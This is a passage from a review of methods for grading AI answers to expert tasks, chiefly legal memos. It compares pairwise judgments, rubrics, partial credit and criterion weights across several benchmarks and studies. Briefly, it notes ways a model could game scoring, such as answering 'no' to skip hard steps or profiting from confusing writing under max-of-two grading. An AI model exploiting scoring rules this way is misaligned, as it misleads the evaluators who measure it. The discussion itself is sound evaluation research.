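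The most experienced lawyers were the worst at recovering the order. Those with at least 20 years of experience chose the higher-level response in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The groups are small, and senior lawyers may have disliked long memos. Still, if comparisons worked mainly by drawing on deep expertise, the most experienced lawyers should have done best, so the pattern fits the argument about tacit knowledge less well than the argument that comparing is easier than scoring.

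### Why the rubrics did so badly

The rubrics may have done poorly because the higher-level and lower-level responses earned the same points on about three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons. Even when an "excellent" response was compared with an "intermediate" one, it earned more points on only 14.1% of the comparisons and fewer on 10.5%.

All the responses came from the same capable model and the same documents, so many of them probably contained the same basic points. A rubric that checks for those points would correctly give the responses equal scores. In five rubrics the researchers examined, 67 of 84 criteria concerned one of the six qualities, but mostly completeness, so a memo with better judgment or more nuance had few ways to earn extra points.

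This counts against these particular rubrics as much as against rubrics in general, because the experiment tested only one set. Nagl objects that nobody had validated those rubrics against graded answers. Some evidence suggests that better criteria would help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes CalibratedRubric, a method that drops criteria on which judges often disagree, and reports that it raised agreement with the human labels in JudgmentBench.

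Deductions explain much of the failure when a model applied the rubrics, but little of it when lawyers did. On average, GPT-5.4 gave "excellent" memos more positive points than "intermediate" ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so their total was slightly lower (7.3 against 7.5). Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. For the lawyers, the share rose only from 57% to 63%. Some deductions may have been deserved, since the rubrics penalise irrelevant material and invented facts, and a longer memo has more room for both.

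Nagl also doubts that the responses resemble real differences in quality. The instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. The researchers tried mixed profiles, strong on some qualities and weak on others, and GPT-5.4 still recovered the order more often with comparisons (58%) than with rubrics (45%). No lawyers judged the mixed profiles.

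All eight models that acted as judges in the main experiment did better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% without them. Because the "better" response was almost always the longer one, a high win rate could come from good judgment or from a preference for longer responses.

Agreement with people isn't enough to show that a model judges well, as the results for two OpenAI models illustrate. When comparing answers, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini ordered the levels more like the lawyers than GPT-5.4 did (a correlation of 0.611 against 0.375). But its choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count and headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions from these features scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini may have matched the lawyers partly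 because both relied on the same surface features.

### Tests in which criteria did better

In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) found that grading by criteria had a large advantage over giving a single grade. Their method, DeCE, compares a response to a legal question with an expert's reference answer. To measure recall, a model turns the requirements in the reference answer into criteria and checks whether the response meets each one. To measure precision, it splits the response into factual statements and checks each against the full reference answer. A memo that omits the need for written notice would score lower on recall, and one that invents a clause would score lower on precision.

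*Thomson* (2026), a later paper by DeCE's developers, explains that four legal experts with at least ten years' experience provided the standard. The main results use a combined score that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A response with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.64, and one with the values reversed scores 0.82, because recall counts for more. In tests by Yu and colleagues, DeCE's scores correlated with the experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.48 for model judges that grade several general dimensions, 0.35 for a single overall grade from a model, and 0.12 for measures of shared wording. Experts had to revise only 11.95% of the criteria that the model wrote.

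DeCE was tested against single grades, not pairwise comparisons, so its results do not contradict JudgmentBench. Together the two studies suggest that a single grade is the weakest form of whole-answer judging. DeCE's criteria have no expert-assigned weights. They are drawn from one reference answer, an approach that suits questions of settled law better than a memo with several defensible recommendations.

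*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2025) did include comparisons between answers. It had models regrade student law exams from four US courses. According to Nagl's summary, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric was no better than grading them separately with it. Real students wrote the 205 scripts, so the differences between them did not come from prompts. But the model's grades were judged against those of the professor whose rubric it used, which should favour any method that follows the rubric.

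*Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) tested comparisons against ordinary exam grades in Norway, which examiners give for the whole paper with the help of a written guide. Nine examiners each made 90 comparisons among 107 law exams. The resulting rankings were highly reliable, at 0.85 and 0.89 for the two courses. More than 90% of the papers came within one grade of their original grade, but fewer than half received exactly the same one.

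Egelandsdal and Færstad then looked at the papers where the methods disagreed. One paper rose from a C to an A under comparison. Its structure was very clear, but expert reviewers found the legal reasoning superficial and gave it a strong D and a weak C. Of the 25 papers that fell by one grade, an expert rated 17 as hard to read. Examiners said presentation had influenced them more than they intended.

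Reliable rankings can therefore be based on a feature that all the judges notice quickly. Length raises the same concern in JudgmentBench, though here the concern arose with real exam papers. The ordinary grades are also an imperfect standard, since a single examiner usually gave them.

### Time, and what a preference leaves out

Speed is a weaker argument for comparisons than JudgmentBench suggests, because a careful comparison takes as long as reading the work. In one of the Norwegian courses, two examiners took a median of 18 to 24 seconds per comparison, although each paper had 1,000 to 3,000 words. In the other course, where papers were longer and examiners had to write a short justification, the four medians ranged from 2 to 22 minutes. GDPval's experts needed more than an hour on average to compare work that often included spreadsheets and slides.

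The number of comparisons also matters. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite a study in which five science teachers spent 14 hours comparing 154 short answers, while ordinary marking took 3 hours. However, comparing answers avoids the work of writing rubrics.

A bare preference also gives no reasons. If a lawyer prefers memo A to memo B, the developer of the model that wrote B doesn't know whether memo B gave the wrong notice period or just put the recommendation too late. Benchmark builders can ask judges for explanations, as GDPval's did. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these explanations and found that GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting, while three rival models lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. But judges differ in what they mention, so an explanation that doesn't mention the notice period doesn't show that the judge checked it.

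Pairwise comparison also doesn't give an answer a score independent of its rival. If two legal memos both recommend that the client breach the contract, one of them still wins. A model's Elo rating or win rate can also fall because its opponents improved, even if its own work hasn't changed. Comparing the model's work with a person's helps, but the score then depends on how good that person's work was.

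Turning a ranking into absolute grades brings back the judgment that comparisons were meant to avoid. In the Norwegian tax law course, the coordinator spent nearly ten hours deciding where each grade should begin. With those boundaries, a net 12.5% of papers lost a grade. Moving every boundary two places in one direction raised that to 25%, while moving them two places the other way meant a net 6.3% gained one.

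Finally, preferences are harder to audit than verdicts on single criteria. To check a preference, someone has to repeat the whole comparison, and an honest second judge may choose differently. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched that of the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, though the lawyers were mostly judging different versions of the responses.

### Comparisons guided by a rubric

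Several methods still compare responses but give the judge a rubric. In the simplest, from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge decides which of two responses better meets a list of criteria overall, or declares a tie. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (2026) adds weights to the criteria and has the judge rate both responses from 0 to 10. Both methods direct the judge's attention to the criteria, but the judge still combines them without a formula, so a reader cannot recalculate the result.

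*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) keeps more detail by having the judge give a verdict on each response for every criterion and also say which response is better on it. For the supply contract, two memos might both meet the criterion of naming a real cost of negotiating, one with a small administrative fee and the other with a large release payment. The judge could still prefer the memo with the cost that matters. With yes-or-no verdicts alone, the memos would tie, as the responses in JudgmentBench did on most criteria. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons that give a reason for each criterion on legal answers.

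A benchmark can also use both methods. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis grades task success with a rubric and combines the pairwise results for task success with those for analytical quality and presentation. The rubric covers what the task requires, and the other results can reflect qualities that are hard to list as criteria, but the final Elo rating is still relative.

Comparing responses can also help with writing criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) extracts new criteria from the differences between two responses. A lawyer who can't list everything that makes a memo good may be able to explain why they prefer one of two memos, and that explanation can become a criterion for later responses.

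*SCAN* (2025) tested this idea step by step with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Accuracy was 56.9% with single grades, 61.3% with criteria that the judge wrote directly, and 64.7% with criteria drawn from a prior comparison of several models' answers. Adding a baseline answer for the judge to compare with raised it to 69.6%.

A rubric adds less when the judge is already comparing responses. *MENLO* (2025), which tests how natural models' writing sounds in 47 languages, gave judges detailed guidelines for a five-point scale. The guidelines improved pairwise judging by only about one percentage point but helped more when judges graded responses one at a time. *MENLO* suggests that a second response already gives the judge something to measure against. A rubric may therefore add little when comparing responses if a builder only wants a ranking. The stronger reason to include one is that it records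 why a response won.

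## Whether rubrics credit valid answers their authors did not foresee

A rubric makes room for different answers only if its criteria do. Suppose the expert writing the rubric for the supply contract starts from a model memo that recommends giving notice, and turns each of its main points into a criterion. Two of the four merits would then become narrower:

| Weight | Open wording | Wording taken from the model memo |
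|---|---|---|
| +10 | identifies the clause that governs termination | the same |
| +5 | recommends a course the contract permits, with reasons | recommends giving 90 days' notice, with reasons |
| +3 | states the notice period correctly | the same |
| +2 | names a cost of the chosen course | names the loss of the supplier for other goods |

The −6 penalty for advising a breach is unchanged. A very good memo that recommends negotiating an exit earns all 20 points with the open wording but only 13 with the narrow wording, a score of 0.65. A weaker memo that recommends notice and names no cost earns 18. The narrow rubric has the same fault as exact match, but the fault is harder to see because the negotiation memo still earns most of the points and looks like mediocre work.

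Published grading schemes can reserve most of their points for one method. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write proofs for mathematics olympiad problems, using seven-point schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. One problem is to count the pairs of grid paths that never meet. Its scheme gives six points for the steps of counting all pairs and subtracting those that meet, and one point for the right answer, 1,750. A complete and correct solution that counted the non-meeting pairs directly, row by row, would earn only one point if the grader applied the scheme literally.

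Rubric writers have a reason to be specific, because a benchmark needs criteria that separate good responses from bad ones. *C2* (2026), which trains a model to write more discriminating rubrics, compared 80 rubrics from the original model with 80 from the trained one. The number of rubrics without errors rose from 28 to 42, but the number of over-constrained ones also rose, from 10 to 15. A difference of five rubrics could be chance, though *C2* attributes it to the training.

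### Defensible answers and follow-on errors

Nagl's review, which covers sources up to October 2026, gives the fullest account of how a fair grader would have to treat unexpected answers. Its two main requirements come from German examination rules. An examiner may not mark a defensible solution as wrong, and may not penalise a follow-on error, one that results only from an earlier wrong decision, as if it were new. The examiner can still decide how much a follow-on error counts.

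Suppose the company gives notice on 1 April and the rubric has a criterion for the contract's end date, 30 June. A memo that gives the notice period as 30 days will put the end date at 1 May. With a fixed criterion, the memo loses points for both the notice period and the date. A criterion that follows the legal rule would give credit for a date that fits the notice period stated in the memo, so 1 May would earn the points and 15 May would not.

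This rule is less clearly right for a benchmark. Exam law protects candidates, but a client who relies on a wrong date suffers the same harm whatever caused the mistake. A builder who wants to measure whether clients can rely on a memo may therefore require the correct end date. The builder should then choose the total penalty deliberately rather than let it depend on how many criteria happen to use the notice period.

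Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on either requirement. An expert grading without a rubric can recognise a sound solution that nobody foresaw, but an expert using a rubric can credit only the solutions it lists, unless they depart from it.

The closest evidence comes from BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, where a model judge applied ten general criteria and compared each solution with a reference solution. Its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. Its grades differed most from theirs on presentation and on results that candidates had reached by a different line of reasoning. The second difference is what one would expect from a judge with a single reference solution, but it doesn't show how a judge with a good task-specific rubric would do.

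### Criteria about reasoning instead of results

Nagl proposes that criteria should credit the argument and not the bare result. In a legal task, points would go to stating the legal requirement, applying the facts to it and weighing the arguments. In the contract rubric, "recommends giving 90 days' notice" could become "compares the recommended course with an alternative, using the terms of the contract". A memo recommending notice and one recommending negotiation can both meet this criterion, but a memo that only guesses the expected recommendation can't.

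The judge then has to decide whether an argument is sound, which is harder than checking whether a memo recommends notice. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model made similar decisions when it graded calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of its gradings and judged 10.67% incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the model made two main kinds of error. It penalised valid methods that the rubric didn't list, and it was too lenient towards explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained faulty reasoning.

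More open criteria should reduce the first kind of error, but they may increase the second by giving the judge less to check against. The study doesn't report how common each kind was, so it can't show whether more open criteria would be worthwhile.

A judge with more discretion may also favour the conventional view. Nagl cites a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners disagreed about answers on points that the grading rules left open. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. The examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer, so the study didn't test alternative answers. But a judge with this tendency might well reject an unusual argument.

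### Separate paths for alternative answers

If the alternatives are known, the writer can give each its own criteria. One scheme in *QED-Nano* for a geometry problem offers seven points for either a proof that uses a known theorem about pairs of points in a triangle or one that works directly with angles. The contract rubric could likewise have one path for notice, with the loss of the supplier as its downside, and another for negotiation, with a release payment as its downside.

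Paths leave little to the judge's discretion when a response fits one of them, but they only cover alternatives that someone thought of. If the contract allows the company to transfer its obligations to another buyer, a memo recommending a transfer would fail the recommendation and cost criteria on both paths and score 13 out of 20 again.

Paths also complicate the total. In an example from Nagl, question A is worth four points and determines whether question B, worth six, arises at all. Question A might be whether late deliveries entitle the company to end the contract at once, and B how much compensation it could then claim. A candidate who argues convincingly that the answer to A is no has no reason to discuss B:

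| Treatment of question B | Score for a perfect answer to A |
|---|---|
| keep its six points in the total | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| remove its six points from the total | 4/4 = 1.00 |

If the rubric keeps points for work that a lawful answer didn't need, that answer is penalised for leaving the work out. If the rubric removes those points, a shorter answer gets full marks, and a model could avoid the hard part of a task by answering no. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule that gives both paths comparable chances to earn points. For example, the rubric could give the "no" path six points for explaining what the company can do instead.

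If the right answer to A is yes, a candidate who answers no and therefore doesn't discuss B has made one error, so the judge has to record why a step is missing. The judge also mustn't grade a contradictory answer on its best-scoring path. Otherwise, a memo that recommends both notice and negotiation without choosing between them could get credit for whichever recommendation scores higher.

Nagl recommends that the judge flag any answer that follows no listed path for the examiner. This is the safest option, but it works only if the judge recognizes the answer as unusual rather than simply wrong. It may also require a lot of human grading. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, graders had to send about 70% of the items to people to match human accuracy, although most of those items probably had nothing to do with unforeseen methods.

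An option that takes less work is to reserve up to a tenth of the points for sound work that the rubric doesn't cover, and to require a written reason for awarding them. In the contract rubric, that is two points. If the builder adds them to the existing total, the negotiation memo's score rises from 13 to 15 under the narrow wording, which is still three points below the score of the weaker memo that recommends notice.

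### Credit for steps with the same logical role

Another option is to keep the rubric but tell the judge to treat it as advice, which Qu and colleagues tested in a grading prompt. If a proof uses a different valid method, the judge matches its steps to checkpoints with the "same logical role" and awards those points. The student who counted the grid paths directly could earn credit for justifying the row-by-row count, because that step has the same role as justifying the subtraction. For the supply contract, a release payment would have the same role as the loss of the supplier.

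A judge who grades by the purpose of each criterion can credit methods the rubric doesn't list, but has to work out what that purpose was and whether an unfamiliar step achieves it. Two judges could reasonably disagree. A generous judge might also give credit for a step that is missing or wrong.

The available evidence favours the stricter judge. Qu and colleagues compared five prompts on 438 solutions to 22 problems that people had graded. They measured error on relative scores:

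relative score = score of a solution − average score of all solutions to the same problem

error = average absolute difference between the judge's relative scores and the human ones

The tolerant prompt had an error of 1.43 points, compared with 1.21 for a strict version. In a separate test that used Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the standard, adding a reference proof raised the same judge's error slightly, from 1.19 to 1.26, which could mean that the judge graded other proofs too strictly against it.

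The strict prompt's lower error doesn't show that it handles unforeseen methods better, because Qu and colleagues don't report results for unusual proofs separately. If most of the 438 solutions used the expected method or were simply wrong, a strict judge could have lower error overall while misgrading every unusual proof. The two prompts also overlap, since the strict one still contains the instruction about logical roles but adds that the judge must follow the scheme and penalise omitted steps. The result is better evidence that leniency increases grading error than that rubrics should ignore alternatives.

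### A fixed and a flexible rubric

The calculus study combined strict and tolerant grading. For most questions, a fixed rubric gave points for specific steps, and a flexible one rewarded any coherent route to the answer. The model graded each solution once with each rubric, and the higher score counted:

final score = max(fixed score, flexible score)

Yu and colleagues tested this rule on the last two quizzes in each of two courses, which had harder problems with more possible solutions. On all four quizzes, the higher score was closer on average to the teaching assistants' grades than the score from either rubric alone.

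In the worked example, students had to find the sum of an infinite series (4/243) for three points. One student's correct but untidy solution got 3 points under the flexible rubric, matching the teaching assistant's grade, and 2 under the fixed one. The student had used the standard method and had correctly found the ratio, the first term and the sum, each worth one point under the fixed rubric. The judge took off half a point for confusing notation around the first term, and another half because the student left the sum as an unsimplified fraction and didn't justify the limit. The flexible rubric therefore led to a fairer grade, but the example doesn't show that it would credit an unforeseen method.

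The higher score may also have an advantage simply because both rubrics were too harsh. Over 3,945 answers, the system graded 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants on average. Picking the higher of two scores that are too low would bring the grades closer to the assistants' even if no student had used an unusual method. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the rule thoroughly with alternatives such as averaging.

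Picking the higher of two scores also turns random error into a bonus. If both scores are right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, then

expected final score = true score + s/√π ≈ true score + 0.56s

With errors of half a point, the average bonus is 0.28 points. The bonus is larger for responses that are hard to judge, so the rule could favour models that write confusingly. The same model applies both rubrics, so the errors are probably correlated, which would make the bonus smaller.

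The flexible rubric also leaves most of the decision to the judge. If this rubric produces the higher score, the final grade is close to what a judge would give the whole answer using a few guidelines, and a reader can't trace each point to a specific criterion. A benchmark that uses this method should report both scores, because a person should read any response where they differ widely.

### Whether errors are easier to list than merits

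Chen and colleagues argue that rubric generation "has no anchor" when a task has no single correct answer, because nobody can define which criteria a response should satisfy. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) argues more narrowly that rubrics derived from a reference answer end up either too generic, because one answer can't represent the whole range of valid ones, or too specific, penalising equally valid alternatives.

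The narrower claim describes the contract rubric well, but the broader one goes too far. Some criteria come from the contract, such as the termination clause and the notice period, and apply whatever the memo recommends. Others come from professional standards, such as giving reasons for a recommendation. An expert can write both kinds without a model memo. The openly worded rubric is rightly generic about the recommendation and specific about the notice period.

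*When Rubrics Fail* proposes counting errors instead and tests the idea on virtual try-on, where a model generates a picture of a person wearing a chosen garment. Many different pictures would be acceptable, but there are relatively few kinds of error, and a judge can point to each one. The method is meant for tasks with many valid outputs, where quality means having no errors and someone can list and locate them.

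Legal advice meets these conditions only in part. Inventing a clause or advising a breach is an error whatever course a memo recommends, so an expert can list such errors in advance. But a list of errors can't distinguish a memo that only describes the options correctly from a better one that uses the right to give notice as a bargaining tool.

Error lists can also penalize valid answers. "Fails to recommend notice" repeats the original problem by rewording it as a fault, and it would take points from a sound memo that recommends negotiation. Before adding a fault, the writer should check that no defensible answer could contain it. That check still takes foresight, though probably less than listing every good answer. For example, the memo recommending a transfer would lose no points under a list limited to invented clauses, factual mistakes and advice to breach the contract.

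### The CARMO theorem

In *CARMO*, a paper on model-written criteria, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that seems to show that every fixed rubric must fail. For any finite set of criteria c₁ to cₙ that a judge applies to every question-response pair, there is some measure of true quality, R, that has no correlation with any weighted sum of those criteria. The best prediction of R from the criteria is then no better than giving every response the average score.

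The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space. With n criteria, weighted sums cover at most n dimensions after subtracting averages. If the possible questions and responses span more dimensions than that, some R lies at right angles to all the criteria:

Cov(cᵢ, R) = 0 for every i, so Cov(α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β, R) = 0 for all weights α and any constant β

Four equally likely memos and two criteria are enough for an example:

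| Memo | Correct clause | Correct notice period | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R averages 0.5 both among memos with the correct clause and among those without it. The same holds for the notice period, so no choice of weights can predict R. But this R gives a memo with both facts wrong the same score as one with both right, which no lawyer would accept. The theorem proves that some such R exists, but not that it resembles anything people mean by quality.

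Gupta and colleagues' theorem covers only weighted sums. In the example, a rule that gives 1 when the two verdicts agree and 0 when they differ would recover R exactly. Gupta and colleagues say they don't mean the theorem as a refutation of how fixed criteria perform in practice. Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the probability that a fixed rubric matches true quality approaches zero as tasks become more varied, however carefully someone designs the rubric, because the theorem contains no such probability.

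The theorem is most relevant to criteria that many tasks share. What makes a response good differs between a legal memo, a poem and a spreadsheet, so a single set of criteria and weights will probably fit some of them badly, while a task-specific rubric has to fit only one measure of quality. The theorem still applies to such a rubric, since one could invent a strange R for the contract task alone, but the expert chose the criteria with a particular idea of quality in mind. The rubric fails if it leaves out part of that idea, as the narrow wording does, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often experts make that mistake.

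Gupta and colleagues conjecture that a model could avoid the problem by writing new criteria for each question. Benchmarks with a separate expert rubric for each task already vary their criteria this way. New criteria may not help with unforeseen answers, because a model that writes them from one reference answer can make them as narrow as a person can.

### An experiment with answers written after the rubric

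A direct test would have rubric writers finalize the criteria, weights and instructions for, say, 71 tasks before anyone looks for unforeseen answers. For each task, experts who haven't seen the rubric would then write one answer that takes the usual approach and one that doesn't. A separate panel would drop any pair whose answers aren't both defensible and equally good. Judges would grade the remaining answers without knowing which ones take the usual approach.

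The main result would be the average difference within these pairs:

gap = rubric score of the usual answer − rubric score of the unusual answer

If the rubric credits unforeseen answers fairly, the gap should be close to zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

number of pairs = 7.84 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. For a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15, that is 71 pairs, so the researchers should start with more tasks to allow for the pairs the panel drops.

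The experiment also needs bad answers, because a judge that accepts everything would show no gap. For legal graders, Nagl suggests checking that removing the decisive reason from an answer lowers its score and that adding an invented authority does not raise it. To test follow-on errors, the experimenter changes an early decision and rewrites the later steps to match. The score should fall only as far as the examiner's rule allows, and the judge should still catch any new error in the later steps.

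The researchers could grade the same answers with a narrow rubric, criteria about reasoning, separate paths, the instruction about logical roles, and the higher of a fixed and a flexible score. They could also test the other two scoring methods on these answers, using an equivalence check and pairwise comparisons. The best method would close the gap without giving the flawed answers more credit.

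The gap alone wouldn't show how wrong a benchmark's results are, because experts would have written the unusual answers on purpose. The researchers would also need to measure how often models give such answers. If 10% of a model's responses are valid but unforeseen and each loses 0.25, its benchmark score is 0.025 too low. Another model that always gives the usual answers would lose nothing, and could rank first for that reason alone.

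## Whether weights reflect importance, and what partial credit hides

Even a rubric whose criteria accept every good answer can misjudge one by weighting the criteria badly. Suppose one memo on the supply contract only identifies the termination clause, and another only states the notice period and names a cost:

| | Expert's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clause only | 10/20 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
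| Notice period and cost | 5/20 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The verdicts are the same in both columns, so which memo ranks first depends only on the weights. The right clause counts as much as the three other merits combined.

A criterion with a large weight has little effect on a ranking if nearly every response gets the same verdict on it. For a yes-or-no criterion with weight w that a share p of responses meet, the standard deviation of the points is w√(p(1 − p)). If 95% of memos identify the clause, worth 10 points, and half give a sound recommendation, worth 5, the standard deviation is 2.2 points for the clause and 2.5 for the recommendation, so the recommendation does slightly more to separate the memos despite having half the weight.

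### Model rankings under other weights

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested how much weights matter for ranking models. Their 100 tasks come from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger, and at least four bankers worked on each task. The rubrics average 150 criteria, with weights of 1 ("nice to have"), 3 (minor), 5 (major) and 10 (critical). Lau and colleagues recalculated the ranking of nine models with three other sets of weights. They also tripled the weights in each of six categories, one category at a time.

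| Change | Rank correlation with the original | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.944 | third and fourth swap |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 | none |
| 1, 9, 25, 100 | 1 | none |
| One category tripled | 0.944 for four categories, 1 for two | third and fourth swap in four cases |

The rank correlation here is Kendall's τ, which compares the models in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

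Nine models form 36 pairs, so swapping one pair gives a Kendall's tau of (35 − 1)/36 = 0.944. No change of weights swapped more than one pair. The two models that swapped, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

The ranking was easy to preserve because most of the models were far apart. GPT-5.4 scored about 58% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 29%. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, and models with closer scores could change places more often. None of the three alternative scales gave a minor criterion more weight than a critical one. The test therefore shows that the exact size of the weights mattered little, but it is weaker evidence about weights that put the criteria in the wrong order.

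In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) report a similar result for a different kind of weight. They tested three AI agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Half of each score comes from yes-or-no checks, about 15 per task, and half from an expert's grades of 0 to 3 on five criteria. Under four other splits between the checks and the grades, the agents' average scores moved by less than one point.

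This doesn't test the weights of individual criteria, because the five grades always counted equally. Reweighting also can't change the score of a response that the expert gave a 0 on any criterion, because the scoring rule sets its overall score to 0. This happened to 41.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. Asthana and colleagues write that the order of the agents stayed the same, but they give that order as Claude, Gemini, o3, which is the reverse of the order in their main results. The calculation should be rechecked before anyone relies on it.

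### The older case for equal weights

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about prediction formulas in the 1970s. Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued mathematically that replacing the best weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed cases in which equally weighted formulas predicted outcomes better than experts' overall judgments. Dawes thought experts are good at choosing what to look at and much worse at combining the information. If the same is true of rubrics, an expert's main contribution is the list of criteria, and a long debate over whether a criterion should be worth 5 points or 7 is a waste of time.

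The argument has conditions. Every predictor has to point in the same direction, so faults need a negative sign, and the predictors need comparable scales. No predictor should deserve vastly more weight than the others. Equal weights also do better when the predictors tend to rise and fall together. If n criteria have the same standard deviation and each pair has a correlation of r, then

correlation between weighted and equally weighted scores = m√(1 + (n − 1)r) / √((1 − r)q + rnm²)

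Here m is the average weight and q is the average of the squared weights. The second column of results below assumes a rubric as long as those in BankerToolBench, with the four weights equally common:

| Correlation between criteria | Four merits of the contract rubric | 150 criteria with weights 1, 3, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.684 | impossible |
| 0 | 0.851 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | 0.890 | 0.986 |
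| 0.3 | 0.937 | 0.996 |

In a long rubric, the choice of weights matters little only if responses that meet one criterion also tend to meet others. With 150 criteria, even a slight tendency is enough. In a short rubric with conflicting criteria, such as completeness and brevity, the choice of weights still matters a lot.

Wainer and Dawes were also writing about predicting observable outcomes, such as a student's later grades. A rubric score usually has no such outcome to check against, because the weights are part of the definition of a good response. If a lawyer believes that advice based on the wrong clause is worthless, a correlation of 0.89 doesn't justify equal weights for the memos on which the two scores disagree.

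### Weights that run against a panel's judgment

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined the weights themselves. Their taxonomy of rubric failures, RIFT, has nine types. Four concern how a criterion is written: subjective language, no clear way to verify it, several requirements in one, and excessive rigidity. The others are missing criteria, redundant criteria, criteria that don't fit the task, criteria that a response can satisfy without being good, and badly calibrated weights.

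Researchers tested whether measurements of a rubric could reveal its faults by having a model damage 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. Half came from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A simple classifier used the changes in 17 measurements to identify which of eight types of damage each rubric had, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubrics and was right 56.7% of the time, but its task was harder because it didn't see the undamaged versions.

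Bad weights were the hardest fault to detect. When Aich and colleagues moved points from important criteria to unimportant ones, 16 of the 17 measurements didn't change, because the wording of the criteria stayed the same. A reviewer who checks only the wording would also miss the problem.

They therefore compared the weights with a panel's view of what each task required. The panel consisted of five expert profiles that GPT-5.5 wrote for each task. Each simulated expert voted on whether a criterion was essential, and a formula that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 turned the votes into a ratio:

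content validity ratio = (essential votes − 2.5) / 2.5

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody considers the criterion essential, to 1, when everyone does. If the weights match the panel's priorities, criteria with higher ratios should have larger weights. In 48 rubrics where this comparison was possible, the average rank correlation between weights and ratios was only 0.195. The correlation was negative in ten of them, so the experts who set those weights tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.

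This finding is a reason to check weights, but it doesn't prove that ten experts got them wrong. The five panel members came from the same model, and no human panel confirmed their votes. Chance could also explain some of the ten cases. The published statistics imply that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30 across rubrics. Correlations for rubrics with a dozen criteria would vary by about that much even if the weights were unrelated to the panel's votes, though chance would cause less variation in longer rubrics.

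### How much score survives a core failure

Aich and colleagues also measure how cheaply a response can fail something essential. They call a criterion core if most of the panel votes for it. Failure score retention is the share of the full score that a response keeps if it fails the core criterion with the smallest weight and does everything else right:

failure score retention = 1 − smallest core weight / (P + N)

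P and N, again the total points for merits and faults, add up to 26 in the contract rubric. If the +10 and +5 criteria are core, the result is 1 − 5/26 = 0.81. A memo could therefore keep 81% of the score without the sound recommendation the client asked for. Dividing by the positive points alone would give it 15/20 = 0.75.

The 60 expert rubrics had a high average retention of 0.950, but much of this may be due to the rubrics' length. If a rubric has k core criteria, the smallest weight among them is at most 1/k of the points, so retention is at least 1 − 1/k. With 20 core criteria, retention is at least 0.95 whatever weights the expert chose.

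High retention is therefore a sign that points from other criteria are offsetting failures, which any long weighted sum allows. In a rubric with 150 criteria and the four BankerToolBench weights in equal numbers, the weights total about 712 points. A response that fails one critical criterion loses 10 points, or 1.4% of the total. Raising the weight from 10 to 20 would still leave the loss below 3%.

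### Estimating weights from comparisons

If experts' weights are doubtful, a model could estimate them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts with examples in which equal weights favour the worse answer. In one, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a response that names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing, because each of these additions meets a separate criterion.

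Their method asks a model which of two criteria matters more for the task, and repeats the question for every pair. The model sees each pair in both orders, and if its answers disagree, the two criteria count as equally important. Each clear preference means that the first criterion should have α times the weight of the second. The method then finds the weights that best fit all these ratios by solving

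Aw = λw

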